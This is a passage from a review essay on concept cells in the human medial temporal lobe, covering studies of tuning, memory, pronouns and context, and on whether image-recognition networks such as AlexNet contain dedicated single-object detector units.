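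A memory experiment gave stronger evidence. While patients were learning a set of pictures, 116 of 1,162 neurons had a region, and these regions also predicted responses to new pictures in a later recognition test. But only 30 of the 116 neurons had a region in both phases. Chance alone would give about 14, since 140 neurons had a region in the recognition phase. In 16 of the 30, more than half of the region stayed the same. Cao and colleagues interpret this mixture as a balance between stable and flexible coding, although false positives would also make regions disappear between phases.

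Patients also recognised pictures inside a neuron's region more often than other pictures. The researchers suggest that the region code helps the brain store these pictures. Attention could also explain the result, because a picture that caught a patient's attention during learning might both make neurons fire more and be easier to remember.

It is hard to find pictures that separate appearance from meaning. Cao and colleagues describe a neuron that responded to chairs and also to an indoor scene labeled "apple", but not to other photographs of apples. They take this as evidence that the neuron follows visual features instead of categories. But an indoor scene is also closer in meaning to chairs than the label "apple" suggests.

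Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a neuron that is harder to explain by appearance. It responded to the inside and outside of an aeroplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*. An actor and an aeroplane share no obvious visual features and belong to different categories. If this cell has a tuning curve, the relevant distances between stimuli must reflect the patient's associations.

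Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, built a feature space from electrical recordings in patients' visual cortex rather than from an artificial network. They report that MTL neurons also respond to particular regions of this space, so the regions are less likely to be a by-product of the artificial network. But objects in the new space also cluster by category, so the result does not separate appearance from meaning either.

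### Testing a cell's neighbours

The most direct evidence for tuning curves comes from an October 2025 preprint, *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. The researchers analysed neurons' spikes during the experiment, and when a stimulus produced a response, they chose new stimuli based on their similarity in meaning to the first. This "closed-loop" design tests a cell with closely related stimuli, which a fixed set of celebrities usually lacks.

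The preprint reports that concept cells gave graded responses that followed semantic tuning curves. The curves varied in width and steepness and were steepest in the hippocampus. Across the population, models that place concepts in a continuous space of meanings matched the activity better than models based on categories or on networks of links between concepts.

The steep curves in the hippocampus help reconcile this result with the earlier ones. Nineteen of the 35 responsive units in the 2020 study by Rey and colleagues were in the hippocampus. If their tuning was as narrow as the narrow curve in the table, their responses would have looked all-or-none even when tested with fairly close neighbours. The other 16 units were in the amygdala, where the preprint implies gentler slopes, so narrow hippocampal tuning can't be the whole explanation.

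### Characters in a film

Most of what people see is unlike a still picture of an isolated person. Gerken and colleagues, in *Decoding movie content from neuronal population activity*, recorded from 2,286 neurons in 29 patients who watched all of *500 Days of Summer*, an 83-minute film. They trained an artificial network to predict from the neurons' spikes whether a character was on screen.

The researchers measured success with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction. Kappa was 0.31 for the main female character, Summer. She appears in about half the frames, so the network was right about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the researchers divided the frames at random into training and test sets, kappa rose to 0.99 because the test frames were almost identical to neighbouring frames in the training set. They prevented this by leaving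 gaps of 32 seconds between the sets.

Only 46 neurons, about 2 percent, increased their firing when the character Summer appeared, and leaving them out barely changed how well the network could predict her presence. By contrast, more than half the neurons in the parahippocampal cortex responded to camera cuts, and leaving out the responsive neurons made predictions of cuts much worse. The researchers concluded that the medial temporal lobe represents characters through activity distributed across the population of neurons.

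However, the 46 responsive neurons predicted Summer better than 46 unresponsive ones, so they seem to carry more information per neuron, but the other 2,240 neurons can make up for their absence.

The journal's reviewers doubted that the study had shown concept cells to be unnecessary. One wrote that the responses to Summer were weak and variable, perhaps because the patients did not know the film or its actors. The same reviewer noted that the test for a response did not measure selectivity, so some of the 46 neurons might have responded to several characters. Another pointed out that a neuron firing less when Summer appeared would count as unresponsive, even though a decoder could use that decrease. The reviewers also worried that motion, other visual features or overlap between the labels could have contributed to the predictions.

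One reviewer cited a 2007 study by Quian Quiroga and colleagues that had found the opposite with still pictures. In that study, responsive neurons accounted for how well a decoder could identify individual pictures, and unresponsive neurons added nothing. Gerken and colleagues accepted that the unfamiliar film might explain the difference. They said that a decoder might rely more on responsive neurons if the recordings contained neurons that responded more strongly. They also agreed to test for decreases in firing and to measure selectivity. Other teams can now check these points too, because *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie from 2,286 neurons* (Darcher, Gerken and colleagues, 2026) describes a released dataset of the recordings.

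### How much do the methods explain?

The choice of stimuli probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Earlier studies mostly used pictures of unrelated people and things, whereas Reber and colleagues used ten pictures from each category, so a broadly tuned cell had many more chances to respond to a second picture. They give the same explanation for finding lower selectivity than earlier studies.

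The threshold for counting a response can change how wide a cell's curve appears. Suppose the cell with the wide curve in the table fires ten extra spikes at its peak. If a response requires five extra spikes, the cell responds to everything within a distance of 0.24. If it requires only two, the distance grows to 0.36. With stimuli spread evenly over a two-dimensional map, the lower threshold would give 2.3 times as many responses from the same cell. Either threshold turns a smooth curve into a list of responses and non-responses, so such a list can't show that the cell itself is all-or-none.

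Population analyses have the reverse problem, because a group of all-or-none neurons can produce a graded pattern. Rey and colleagues estimate that about 80 percent of the neurons that respond to one picture of a person also respond to another picture of the same person. The overlap is about 40 percent for the person's name, 4 percent for a closely associated person and less than 1 percent for an unrelated one. The similarity between population patterns would therefore fall in steps as the stimuli became less closely related, even if every neuron's response were all-or-none. A continuous model of meaning can therefore fit the whole population well even if no single cell has a smooth tuning curve.

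These differences do not explain everything. Narrow tuning does not explain why the average neuron encodes 26 percent of objects from several categories, and the studies of feature neurons have not separated the effects of appearance from those of meaning. The closed-loop preprint also reports graded responses in the concept cells themselves, and these can't be explained by overlap between populations of all-or-none cells.

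Averaging over showings could still make an all-or-none cell look graded. Suppose a cell fires ten extra spikes whenever the patient thinks of Aniston and none otherwise. If a picture of Kudrow brings Aniston to mind in six showings out of ten, the cell's average response to Kudrow is six extra spikes. A cell with a graded tuning curve could have the same average. In individual showings, however, the all-or-none cell would fire either about ten extra spikes or none, while the graded cell would usually fire about six. Researchers could look for this difference by combining the closed-loop choice of near neighbours with the 30 showings per stimulus that Rey and colleagues used.

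## What do concept cells contribute to memory and recognition?

A cell that fires whenever a patient thinks of Jennifer Aniston may help the patient recognise her, or it may fire because other parts of the brain have already recognised her. Arruda and Quian Quiroga take the second view. They think concept cells supply the representations of people, places and things from which the brain builds memories of events.

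### Seeing with a damaged medial temporal lobe

Concept cells usually start to respond about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears. Arruda and Quian Quiroga argue that responses much later than visual processing probably reflect memory. But timing alone can't rule out a role in recognition, because knowing who someone is comes after seeing the face, and a cell that fires at 300 milliseconds could still help identify the person.

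Brain damage provides better evidence. Surgeons removed parts of both medial temporal lobes from a patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form new memories, and he lost some from the years before the operation. But he performed about as well as healthy people on tests of perception and general knowledge. He knew that he had once had a birthday party but could not recall where it took place or who came.

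Damage to the anterior (front) temporal lobe has nearly the opposite effect. People with semantic dementia, a disease that affects this area, gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, but their memory for events holds up relatively well. When researchers briefly disrupt the area in healthy volunteers with magnetic pulses through the skull, the volunteers do worse on tasks that involve meaning but not on other tasks.

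If a person's knowledge of who people are were stored only in concept cells, H.M.'s operation should have removed much of it. The operation was a cruder version of the one in Lettvin's story, since it removed cells for many people at once. The evidence is limited because the surgeons left some tissue behind, and because normal scores on general tests do not show that H.M. recognised every acquaintance as quickly as before. He also had decades before the operation to learn about the people he knew, so his case shows that old knowledge can survive without much of the MTL, but not that people can learn who a stranger is without it.

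### Firing without a picture

If the cells serve memory, they should fire when a patient recalls something that is not on the screen. Niediek and colleagues tested this with illustrated stories of 6 to 12 slides. They built each story from pictures that had already activated the patient's neurons, and the patient then recalled the items in order. The researchers measured firing in the five seconds before each picture appeared as feedback. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more while patients recalled items whose pictures had activated those cells than while they recalled other items. Concept cells in the parahippocampal cortex did not show this increase.

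The cells were already selective before the patients saw the story, so the brain used existing cells to represent the story's contents. During slow-wave sleep the same cells fired again, often together, but not in the order of the story. Patients could still recite the items in the right order the next morning, so the brain must store the order in some other way.

*Learning of anticipatory responses in single neurons* reports a related effect in patients who saw pictures in a fixed sequence. After only 11 exposures, neurons began to fire before their preferred picture appeared, so this early firing can't be a response to recognising the picture.

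In *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons while patients learned where items belonged. Concept cells fired more on trials that the patients later remembered. The extra firing may have helped to form the memory, but greater attention to an item could explain both the firing and the better memory.

### The word "he" and a picture of a strawberry

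Pronouns are a strict test of whether a cell follows a patient's thoughts, because "he" refers to different people in different sentences. Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues (2024), in *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, analysed 307 hippocampal units recorded during a reading task. Patients read a sentence about two characters, such as Shrek and Fiona going to a restaurant, then a second sentence that began with "he" or "she", and then answered a question about who had done what.

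A cell that responded most strongly to Shrek fired at his name and again at "he" when the word referred to him. It did not respond to "he" if the preceding sentence had not mentioned Shrek, according to ScienceAlert's *Pronouns are closely linked to names in our brains study finds*. Dolan (2024) reports in *Concept cells and pronouns* that patients were more likely to answer correctly when the cell fired strongly at the pronoun. When "he" could refer to either of two men, patients tended to choose Shrek if the cell had responded more strongly to his name, before the pronoun appeared.

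That last result suggests that the cell's activity influences how a patient understands the sentence, but attention could again explain it. A patient more interested in Shrek may respond more strongly to his name and later choose him. The reading task also used only three characters per session, so it tested how many forms of a reference can activate a cell but provided little evidence about how many other people can activate it.

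Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) show in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* that a cell's responses can mislead researchers who ignore what the patient is thinking about. They recorded 2,512 neurons in 12 patients. Each trial began with a question such as "Bigger?", followed by two of four pictures, and the patient chose the picture that best answered it. Sixty-one neurons counted as concept neurons because they responded to only one of the four pictures and responded more strongly to questions that named its subject.

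One of these neurons preferred a picture of a tie. When a picture of a strawberry followed the tie, the neuron fired again during the second picture. Thirty-three of the 61 neurons did this, and the second response came about 400 milliseconds later than the response to a preferred picture.

Two control tasks showed what caused the late responses. In one, patients saw the same kinds of picture pairs but only had to count red crosses between them, and the late responses disappeared. In the other, the question named one of the four items, and patients compared both pictures with that item. If the tie came first but the question named something else, the tie neuron did not respond to the strawberry. If the question named the tie, the neuron responded late to both of the pictures that followed, even though neither showed a tie. There was no clear late response across the concept neurons when patients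 were asked which picture was brighter, which they could answer without thinking about what the pictures showed.

The control tasks make it much more likely that this neuron fired because the patient was thinking about the tie, although the main task alone might have led a researcher to conclude that it codes for both ties and strawberries. A response to a second thing is therefore not always evidence against a dedicated cell. But the patients saw only four pictures, so the experiment can't show that this neuron was dedicated to ties.

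### A relative at the Eiffel Tower

Bausch and colleagues found no sign that these comparisons permanently changed what the neurons responded to. Learning a lasting association can have a different effect. In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) recorded 613 units in 14 patients. They paired a picture of a person with a picture of a landmark, choosing pairs where a unit responded to one picture but not the other. They then trained patients with composite images of the person in front of the landmark and tested whether they could remember who had been where. Patients saw the original pictures separately before and after this training.

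One hippocampal neuron fired at 13.1 spikes a second in response to a member of the patient's family and at 3.6 in response to the Eiffel Tower, no more than its usual rate. After the patient had seen a composite picture of the two once, the neuron's average response to the Eiffel Tower rose to 7.6. Its average response to the landmarks from other pairs fell slightly, so the increase was not a general effect of seeing landmarks repeatedly.

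Of the 51 units that responded to a picture before learning, 21 began to respond to its partner, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Fourteen of the 21 had originally preferred a person, and seven a landmark. The average response to the newly paired picture rose to 2.8 times its earlier size, at about the time the patient learned the pair. Of the 562 units that had not responded to anything at first, 12 developed a response, fewer than the 28 expected by chance. Learning therefore seems to have led cells that already responded to one picture to respond to its partner, rather than recruiting new cells for each pair.

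To compare a unit's two responses, Ison and colleagues used the index

(P − NP) / (P + NP)

where P is the response to the originally preferred picture and NP is the response to its partner. The index is 1 if the unit responds only to the preferred picture and 0 if it responds equally to both. For the neuron that preferred the family member, the average rates give (13.1 − 3.6) / (13.1 + 3.6) = 0.57 before learning. The response to the relative afterwards was 9.4 spikes a second, so the index fell to (9.4 − 7.6) / (9.4 + 7.6) = 0.11. Across all 51 units the average index fell by a similar factor, 5.5. A researcher who first recorded this neuron after the training would have had trouble telling which of the two pictures it originally preferred.

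These results have two possible explanations. The neuron may now respond to the Eiffel Tower itself, or it may still represent the relative and fire because the tower reminds the patient of that person. The second explanation predicts a delay like the one in the tie experiment. Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that in about half the cases, the response to the new picture had no measurable delay relative to the response to the old one, and they conclude that these cells had changed their tuning. This is reasonable evidence for some of the cells, but a small delay is easy to miss in a few noisy trials, and a well-learned association may work faster than a deliberate comparison. In the other half, the response was delayed, so those cells may still have represented only their first concept.

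### Aniston and her co-star

Learning of this kind could explain why the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow. Arruda and Quian Quiroga note that it did not respond to other members of the cast of *Friends*, and they think it reflected an association from the patient's own experience.

De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, found the same tendency in a larger sample, so it is less likely to be a coincidence of one famous cell. They measured how closely people and places were associated, using patients' own ratings and data from the web. Neurons that responded to more than one person or place typically responded to related ones. The patients already knew these people and places, so the associations can last longer than a half-hour experiment.

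*Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization* adds that most neurons with several preferred stimuli respond to each of them in much the same way. This response pattern fits poorly with Bowers's version of a grandmother cell, which should respond most strongly to one person and more weakly to similar ones. It fits a memory system better, because if the cells for two people overlap, activity that starts with one person can spread to the other. The overlap must be partial, though, because if two people activated exactly the same cells, the rest of the brain could not tell them apart.

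### Separate cells for content and context

A memory of an event has to combine the event's parts. A person may remember dinner with a friend last week and another with the same friend last year. The brain could use a different cell for each combination of friend and occasion, or it could combine the activity of cells for the friend and cells for each occasion.

In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of cell. They used the same type of comparison task, with four pictures and five questions, and treated the question as the context. They recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients over 49 sessions. For each neuron, they tested whether its firing while a picture was on the screen depended on the picture, the question, or a specific combination of the two.

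| What the firing depended on | Neurons | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | 597 | about 3 |
| The question | 200 | about 3 |
| A specific combination | 50 | about 3 |

(A neuron can appear in more than one row.)

One neuron responded to a picture of a biscuit whichever question came before it. Another fired during every picture if the question had been "Older?". A third fired to a picture of a train only when patients had to judge which picture was brighter. Cells like the third made up just 1.6 percent of those recorded. Of the 597 neurons whose firing depended on the picture, 524 showed no overall effect of the question.

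The first two rows are not a fair comparison, because the researchers had chosen pictures they already knew would activate neurons. The number of combination cells is also probably too low. Each session had 300 trials with two pictures each, so a given picture appeared about 150 times but followed a given question only about 30 times, which makes a real preference for one combination harder to detect. Even so, the effect of combinations was small when the researchers measured it across all neurons, including those below the threshold for significance.

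Representing concepts and contexts in separate populations takes fewer kinds of cell than giving each combination its own. Four pictures and five questions make 20 combinations, but nine kinds of cell can represent them all if one kind for the picture and one for the question are active together. For 20,000 concepts and 1,000 contexts, separate populations need 21,000 kinds of cell, while a separate kind for each combination would require 20 million. Each event is then a pattern over several cells, even if every cell is dedicated to one person or one context, so the code could be localist for people and distributed for events.

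Suppose a patient met Anna in a café and Boris at a harbour. If the concept cells for all four are active at once, their firing does not show who was where. The brain needs some further link between each person and the right place. Bausch and colleagues found a possible sign of such a link: during their experiment, when a picture neuron in the entorhinal cortex fired, a question neuron in the hippocampus tended to fire about 40 milliseconds later. This pattern was absent before the experiment and remained afterwards, as it would if the task had strengthened connections between the two groups. The finding rests on 40 pairs of neurons from four patients, and only two of the patients showed a clear effect individually.

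Other researchers think the human hippocampus has more cells for particular events. Arruda and Quian Quiroga discuss experiments in which people imagined unique episodes and later recalled them, and some neurons were active both times. They object that each comparison used only one trial, and that a neuron could have responded to the same person or object both times, not to the whole episode. A better test would compare two memories that share a person. They cite a larger study that did this and found no cells specific to one combination.

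### What if the cell codes a memory?

Magyar and Collins warn that researchers may have mislabelled the best-known concept cells. For a patient to recognise Jennifer Aniston in a picture, some part of the brain must represent her. But the recorded cell's firing may be a "downstream consequence" of that representation. The cell might, for example, code a memory of a programme she appeared in. They compare this to a search engine, where one query brings up a list of related items.

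Such a cell could pass every test for a concept cell, because photographs of Aniston, her written name and her spoken name would all bring the programme to mind. Invariance therefore does not show whether the cell stands for the actress or for the memory. Magyar and Collins regard the response to Kudrow as support for the memory interpretation, but it also fits the others, as the table shows.

| What the cell stands for | When it should respond to Kudrow | What else should activate it |
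|---|---|---|
| Aniston only | Late, and only when Kudrow brings Aniston to mind | Other reminders of Aniston |
| Both actresses | About as early as to Aniston | Little else from the series |
| A memory that includes both | About as early as to Aniston | Other parts of that memory, such as the room or the music |

The cell did not respond to the rest of the cast, which is evidence against a memory that involves all of them, but not against a memory of a scene with only the two women. The small number of combination cells in the 2026 experiment makes memory cells seem less likely in general. But a question such as "Older?" provides much less context than an evening in front of the television, so the experiment does not rule them out.

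The tests in the table are practical because they need only a few well-chosen stimuli. Researchers would ask the patient what each picture brings to mind, then measure when the cell responds and how it responds to other parts of the suspected memory.

### Has anyone switched a concept cell off?

None of the experiments described above silenced an identified concept cell in a person and then tested what the person could no longer recognise or remember. Researchers routinely ablate units in artificial networks, but the causal evidence in people comes from damage or disruption to whole brain regions, which can't show what any one cell contributes.

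Feedback experiments come closer to testing the role of single cells. In 2010 Moran Cerf and colleagues showed patients two superimposed pictures and used the firing of neurons that preferred each one to control which became clearer. Patients could often make one picture clearer by concentrating on it. This shows that people can influence these neurons by thinking, but not that the neurons produce the thought, because a computer turned their firing into the change on the screen.

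Bausch and colleagues describe electrical stimulation of context neurons as a future experiment. They predict that a pulse delivered as these neurons reactivate the context would disrupt both their firing pattern and the patient's answers. The result would be hard to attribute to one kind of cell, because a pulse from a micro-wire affects many nearby neurons, and neighbouring neurons in the MTL typically respond to unrelated things.

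Silencing one cell, even perfectly, might reveal very little, because many other cells probably respond to the same person. Activating cells could be more informative. If researchers could make a few cells known to respond to Jennifer Aniston fire without disturbing neighbouring cells, and the patient then reported thinking of her, that would be direct evidence that these cells help bring her to mind.

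## Do image-recognition networks contain single-object detectors?

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, test it on hundreds of thousands of pictures and delete any unit they choose. Bowers and his colleagues used this freedom to find out when networks develop dedicated units that nobody built in. They first studied networks that remember words and later networks that recognise photographs.

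### Networks that remember lists of words

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers, Vankov, Damian and Davis trained networks to remember lists of short invented words, such as "gus" and "diq". A network received the words one at a time, then had to switch on an output unit for every word in the list. The 200 hidden units between input and output developed their roles during training. With each new word, these units also received their own activity from the previous word, so the same units had to hold the whole list.

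The researchers then showed the trained networks single words and looked for hidden units that separated one word or letter from all the others. For a letter, they measured the gap between a unit's weakest response to any word with that letter and its strongest response to any word without it. Activations ran from 0 to 1, and a unit counted as localist if the gap was more than 0.5. They also counted units that switched off only for one word or letter.

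*Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) reports that networks trained with a vocabulary of 30 words developed units for whole words. In the hardest condition, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a unit that coded for them. With a vocabulary of 300 words, too many for 200 units to hold one word each, networks trained on lists of words developed units for letters instead. They had about six letter units after training on lists of three words and 28 after training on lists of five or seven. Networks trained on single words had none.

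In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) made the task harder by requiring networks to recall the words in order. Letter units appeared only when a network learned lists from the large vocabulary. One such unit fired strongly to every word containing a K and hardly at all to other words. Networks trained on single words had no letter units, even when the researchers made learning harder by cutting the hidden units from 200 to as few as 10, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why letter units appear.

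The researchers also took 33 selective units, chosen with a looser cut-off of 0.1 for the gap, and deleted them one at a time. On average, the network failed on about a quarter of the words it would have failed on if the deleted unit were essential, and on almost none of the others. But the effects varied widely. Deleting one unit for the letter "i" made the network fail on every word containing an "i", while deleting another "i" unit, with a nearly perfect gap of 0.99, had no effect. The first unit may have compensated for the loss of the second, but the network's only unit for "x" was also dispensable. So even an almost perfectly selective unit may be unnecessary to the system that contains it.

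### When active patterns blend

Bowers and his colleagues explain the selective units with what they call the superposition catastrophe. If two patterns are active over the same units at once, they blend, and it may be impossible to tell which patterns they were.

The six-unit example from the start shows the problem. In the sparse code, Anna activates units 1 and 2, Boris 2 and 3, the castle 3 and 4, and the harbour 1 and 4. Anna and the castle together activate units 1, 2, 3 and 4, and so do Boris and the harbour. An observer who sees those four units active can't tell which pair the network is representing. In the localist code, the first pair activates units 1 and 3 and the second activates 2 and 4, so the observer can tell them apart.

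Distributed codes do not always fail in this way. In the dense code, each of the six possible pairs of concepts leaves a different unit silent, so an observer can tell which pair is active. Any three concepts, however, switch on all six units, so the observer cannot tell which three are active. Whether combined patterns are ambiguous therefore depends on the particular patterns and on how many are active together.

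The catastrophe concerns how many patterns are active at one moment, unlike the superposition described earlier, which concerns how many features a layer can represent. The two are related because overlapping directions are safe only if few of them are active together. In an experiment in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, a tiny network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was rarely active, the network could represent more than two, with some interference.

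Blending can even be useful. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes a network whose response to a picture of an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of its responses to each alone. If the parts of a sum are distinct enough, a later layer can separate them.

### Do several words need dedicated units?

Martin, who worked with Bowers at the University of Bristol, could not repeat the 2014 result. None of his trained networks contained a unit that reached the 0.5 cut-off. Networks trained on lists of seven words had no more selective units than networks trained on single words. Networks built with LSTMs, a more powerful type of recurrent unit, recalled 98 percent of seven-word lists from the large vocabulary perfectly. Accuracy in the same condition was about 20 percent in the 2014 study. The LSTM networks still contained no selective units for words or letters, even by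 much looser standards.

Martin then measured untrained networks. Those with large random connection strengths, like the ones in 2014, had about as many selective units as his trained networks that started with the same strengths. The most selective unit in any of his experiments, with a gap of 0.498 for one word, was in an untrained network. A unit can therefore look almost dedicated to a word by chance, before any training.

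These experiments show that a network can hold several words without dedicated units. They do not prove the 2014 result wrong, because the networks with settings closest to the original failed to learn the task in Martin's software.

A network can also develop such units without having to hold several things at once. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) describes a network that learned faces one at a time, in which 16 of 500 hidden units each fired to a single person. *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (Bowers, 2017) describes a 1995 experiment by Berkeley and colleagues, whose networks developed localist units when each unit responded most strongly to a medium input, but not when activation rose with the input. Holding several words may encourage dedicated units in some networks, but the type of unit and the form of the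 input also matter.

### 721,536 photographs

Most image-recognition networks classify one picture at a time, so they don't need dedicated units to avoid the superposition catastrophe. But other researchers had already reported "object detectors" in these networks' hidden layers. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) suspected that the disagreement came from how researchers measure selectivity.

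Gale and colleagues studied AlexNet, a network that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, from tiger sharks to wine glasses. Its output layer is localist by design, with one unit for each category. They wanted to know whether any hidden units had become dedicated to a category without being assigned one. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded how 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers responded to them.

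They compared several measures. Precision, which Zhou and colleagues had used in 2015 to identify object detectors, considers only the images that activate a unit most:

precision = number of the top 60 images that belong to the class / 60

In the 2015 work, people judged what the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit had in common, and the unit counted as a detector if its precision was above 0.75. Gale and colleagues used the photographs' category labels instead of human judgments.

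A second measure, class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS), compares averages:

CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other)

where μ_A is the unit's mean activation for images in class A and μ_other is its mean activation for all other images. It is 0 if the means are equal and 1 if the unit's average activation outside the class is zero.

Informedness treats the unit as a detector with a threshold:

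informedness = hit rate − false-alarm rate

As in the ROC test of the Aniston unit, these are the shares of images inside and outside the class that pass the threshold. Researchers try every class and every threshold and keep the largest difference between the two shares, which is the largest vertical distance between a ROC curve and the diagonal that guessing would produce.

The strictest measure is whether every image in the class activates the unit more than any image outside the class. A softer measure sets the activation threshold just high enough to exclude all other images, then records the share of the class's images that still exceed it.

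| Measure | Result in AlexNet's hidden layers |
|---|---|
| Precision | 14 units above 0.9 in the last hidden layer |
| CCMAS | 1,487 of 2,239 units above 0.9 in the last hidden layer |
| Maximum informedness | 0.91 for the best unit |
| Hit rate with no false alarms | 0.08 for the best unit |
| Every image in the class above every other image | No units |

Two thirds of the units in the last hidden layer look highly selective when measured by CCMAS, but no unit in any of the three layers does when measured by the strictest standard.

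### The butterfly unit

One unit shows how the measures can differ. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 were of monarch butterflies, so its precision was 0.98 and it easily qualified as a monarch detector. But the set contained 1,241 photographs of monarchs, so the top 60 included only 5 percent of them, and 72 of the monarch photographs did not activate the unit at all.

Lowering the threshold catches more monarchs but also lets through many other images. Gale and colleagues report that at the threshold where informedness peaked, at 0.82, more than 99 percent of the images that passed were not monarchs. They report the same for the unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, which also preferred monarchs. They call this share a false-alarm rate, but they define that term as the share of non-monarch images that pass.

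The figure for the second unit must be slightly too high. An informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9 percent of the other images pass, or about 65,000. At that limit, all 1,241 monarchs would pass too, and 98 percent of the passing images would be wrong. The conclusion hardly changes, because about 50 wrong images would still pass for every monarch.

Gale and colleagues conclude that the first unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other categories. The network can use such a feature to recognise monarchs, but the unit's output alone does not identify one, so in that sense the unit is not a monarch detector.

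### Why rare things make poor detectors

A hypothetical dataset of 1,000 classes with 700 images each shows why the measures disagree. If the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly all belong to one class, the unit's precision is 1.0, but those images are only 8.6 percent of the class (60/700). Precision would still be 1.0 if the other 640 images did not activate the unit at all.

Suppose a second unit has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, so its informedness is 0.75. Of the 700 images in its class, 560 pass its threshold, but so do 34,965 of the 699,300 other images. Only 1.6 percent of the images that pass belong to its class.

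How good the unit looks depends heavily on the number of classes. In the table, only that number varies, while the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the 700 images per class stay the same.

| Classes | Images of the right class that pass | Other images that pass | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 560 | 35 | 94% |
| 10 | 560 | 315 | 64% |
| 100 | 560 | 3,465 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 560 | 34,965 | 1.6% |

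With 1,000 classes, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08 percent for half the passing images to be right.

A high CCMAS can hide the same problem. Suppose a third unit has an activation of 10 for every image in its class and for 5 percent of the others, and zero for the rest. Its mean activation is 10 inside the class and 0.5 outside, so its CCMAS is 9.5/10.5 = 0.90. Yet 98 percent of the images that activate it are from other classes. Many of AlexNet's units scored above 0.9 partly because most images do not activate a typical unit in these layers, which keeps its average activation outside any class low.

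A unit with a high CCMAS for one class can score almost as high for another. In AlexNet's last hidden layer, units had an average CCMAS of 0.848 for their best class and 0.831 for their second best. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common class among the images that activated it most. Another scored 0.94 for one class, but only 11 of its 100 strongest responses were to that class.

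A unit that is a poor detector on its own can still be useful in combination with others. If three units each have a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent for the same class, and their errors are independent, all three will respond to about 358 images of the class and only 87 others. About 80 percent of the images that activate all three therefore belong to the class. Later layers can combine evidence in this way, so the network can recognise objects even though it lacks single-object detectors.

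### From 700,000 images to 87 pictures

The session in which researchers found the Aniston unit used seven pictures of her alone and 80 other pictures. If the second invented unit preferred Aniston and were tested on the same pictures, it would respond to five or six of the seven and to about four of the 80. More than half of its responses would be to Aniston, compared with 1.6 percent for its preferred class in the large set. The share is higher because the preferred subject makes up 8 percent of the pictures instead of 0.1 percent, not because the unit is more selective.

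The recorded unit perfectly separated the pictures of Aniston from the 80 others, so by Gale and colleagues' strictest measure it was localist for that session. But a unit that responds to every picture of Aniston and to 1 percent of other pictures would have a 45 percent chance of responding to none of the 80 (0.99^80). In the set of 700,000 images, a unit with the same rates would be right in only 9 percent of its responses.

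The size of the test explains only part of the difference between the Aniston unit and AlexNet's best butterfly unit. From the reported figures, the butterfly unit's false-alarm rate at its best threshold was about 4 to 9 percent, so it would respond to about three to seven of 80 random pictures of other things. A short session would probably show that it is less selective than the Aniston unit. But the 80 pictures in the patient's session were a small, carefully chosen sample, and researchers later found that the Aniston unit also fired to Lisa Kudrow.

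A large test can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a dedicated unit look unselective. Bowers describes a study in which Gubian and colleagues recorded from a reading model with a dedicated unit for each of about 30,000 words. Under settings that let the model identify words correctly, each unit responded above its baseline to about 50 different words. The unit for "dog", for example, also responded to "log" and "fog". Waydo and colleagues' estimate for cells in the medial temporal lobe also starts at about 50, so counting responses does not rule out a localist code. As with "blur" and "blue", though, the extra responses are weaker and the words look alike.

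### Can people name what a unit prefers?

Researchers can also generate images that activate a unit as strongly as possible, a method called activation maximization. If the result looks like a lighthouse, the unit might be a lighthouse detector. Gale and colleagues tested for such detectors by generating 100 images for each of 3,299 units in AlexNet. Five or six people looked at each set and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common.

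| Layer | Units for which at least 80% of people saw a common object | How often people's label matched the unit's most active photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 4.3% | 34% |
| First fully connected layer | 3.1% | 23% |
| Output layer | 59.3% | 95% |

(The last column covers only the units in the middle column.)

The output layer is a useful check because each of its units is meant to represent one category. The method usually produces the right label there, so unrecognisable pictures don't fully explain its failure in the hidden layers. One hidden unit produced images that everyone saw as dogs. The photograph that activated it most was also of a dog, a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

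AlexNet is an old network, so Gale and colleagues also tested units that other researchers had labelled as bus detectors in two later ones, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. The labels came from Network Dissection, which compares the part of an image where a unit is active with the part people have marked as a bus. The units were more active for buses on average, and one in VGG-16 averaged 158 for buses and 15 for everything else. But for every unit, at least 40 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly were from other categories, and for some units all 100 were.

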